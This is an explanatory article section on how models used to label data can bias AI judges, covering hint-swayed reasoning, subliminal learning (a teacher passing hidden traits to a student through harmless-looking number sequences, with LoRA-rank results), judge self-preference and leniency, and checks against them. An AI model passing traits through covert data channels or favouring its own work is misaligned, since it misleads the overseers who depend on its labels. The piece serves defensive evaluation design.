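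In work on story feedback, Stahl and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of 1,920 comments, then used those models to train a small model, Gemma-2-9b, to write comments. Five people then rated how constructive the comments were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Human rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.19 |
| Gemma-2-9b, untrained | 3.55 |
| Gemma-2-9b, trained on all three rewards | 3.69 |
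| Gemma-2-9b, trained only to be actionable | 4.01 |

The untrained model already beat Gemini, so human scores explain only the part of the trained model's lead that it gained over the untrained model. People did the final rating, so no related evaluator could have inflated that gain.

Replacing an old labeller with a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer questions whose prompts contained misleading hints, then had a second model read its reasoning and give the final answer. Kimi-K2.5, working alone, was the best of nine models at resisting claims about what the majority believed, with 87.5% of its answers correct. After it read Qwen's reasoning, only 40.0% were correct. GPT-4o, a much older model, answered 88.7% correctly in the same role. Developers should therefore choose a labeller by testing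 it on labelling, under the conditions in which they will use it.

### Hidden traits

A model can pass on a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

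Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction determines how much it can express. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5-7B student mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Without this training, the student mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

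| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, removed the effect, and changing the prompt could remove it too. A student model trained with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen. The title's conclusion may not cover commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service worked.

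This risk looks small when GPT-4o writes rationales for a judge based on Qwen or UI-TARS, because the models don't share a base. It is larger if a developer fine-tunes one copy of an open model as a labeller and another copy as the judge. Kim and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 16, within the range where Nief and colleagues found transmission. A judge also normally runs with the prompt it had in training, and traits were transmitted most strongly under that condition.

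It is unclear whether a trait such as leniency would spread in this way, since the experiments mainly used favourite animals, trees and bands. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones. Checking a judge only for the labeller's known quirks may therefore miss related quirks. Reading the rationales won't help either, because the numbers that transmitted traits in these experiments looked harmless. The practical defence is to use a labeller and a judge with different base models.

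### Checks for circularity

The most useful check is a test set that people have scored and for which the labeller did not choose or filter the steps, suggest scores or write the agent's thoughts. Such a set can reveal errors that the judge inherited from the labeller. If the steps come from the agent that will use the judge, it can also reveal blind spots that the two share, provided the developer reports the proportion of wrong steps the judge approves as well as its overall accuracy. The test set cannot reveal mistakes that the human scorers also make or, if the same team scored the training data, that team's odd conventions.

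When people can't grade enough of the work, the next check is an evaluator from another model family. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rank children's stories by cultural relevance using one judge's scores. It used a judge from another family only for the final evaluation, never to decide when to stop training, adjust prompts, set thresholds or choose between versions. That rule is easy to break by accident. A developer who trains ten judges and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest has indirectly trained on the evaluator.

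A separate evaluator can expose preference leakage, but not errors that model families share. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama would have been a weak check on GPT-4o's students because the two judges hardly differed. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT and Qwen models behaved about as similarly as models from one family, though they measured this with only five prompts. Choosing a dissimilar model isn't enough either, because Kimi-K2.5 was the most unusual model in their set and still accepted Qwen's bad reasoning. The evaluator should give its verdict without seeing the labeller's score or rationale.

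Blind relabelling checks the training data by having people rescore a random sample without seeing the old score, the rationale, any model's suggestion or the agent's name. This can reveal a labeller's self-preference and any influence that suggestions had on the original annotators. The sample should include steps on which the labeller and judge agree. With the error rates from the worked example, people would find about 4 wrong verdicts among 300 agreed steps if the errors were independent, and about 18 if their correlation were 0.5. The check can miss rare mistakes, because a kind of error that affects 0.5% of steps would appear only once or twice in 300 steps.

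To check whether the judge is more lenient with some agents than with others, the developer can calculate the share of each agent's wrong steps that the judge approves. With 200 wrong steps from each of two agents and an approval rate of about 30%, a difference of ten points is slightly more than two standard errors. But one agent's mistakes may be harder to spot. Zarei and colleagues address this by comparing a judge's verdicts on its own work with other judges' verdicts on the same work, then comparing that gap with the usual gaps between judges. Comparing approval rates across agents misses any bias that benefits all the agents equally, such as a preference for confident explanations.

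The most expensive check is to swap the labeller. The developer has a model from another family score the same steps, trains a second judge on those scores with the same base model and settings, and has people review the test steps on which the two judges differ. The comparison shows which of the judge's verdicts depend on the labeller, and the human review shows which labeller was right about them. Two training runs can differ even with identical labels, so the developer should also train the original judge twice to see how much disagreement is normal. Relabelling 52,000 steps with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $780 at the prices in the earlier budget, plus the cost of training. Swapping the judge's base model instead of the labeller tests for blind spots that the judge shares with the agent. Neither swap reveals mistakes that both versions of the judge make, so the developer still needs steps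 scored by people to find them.
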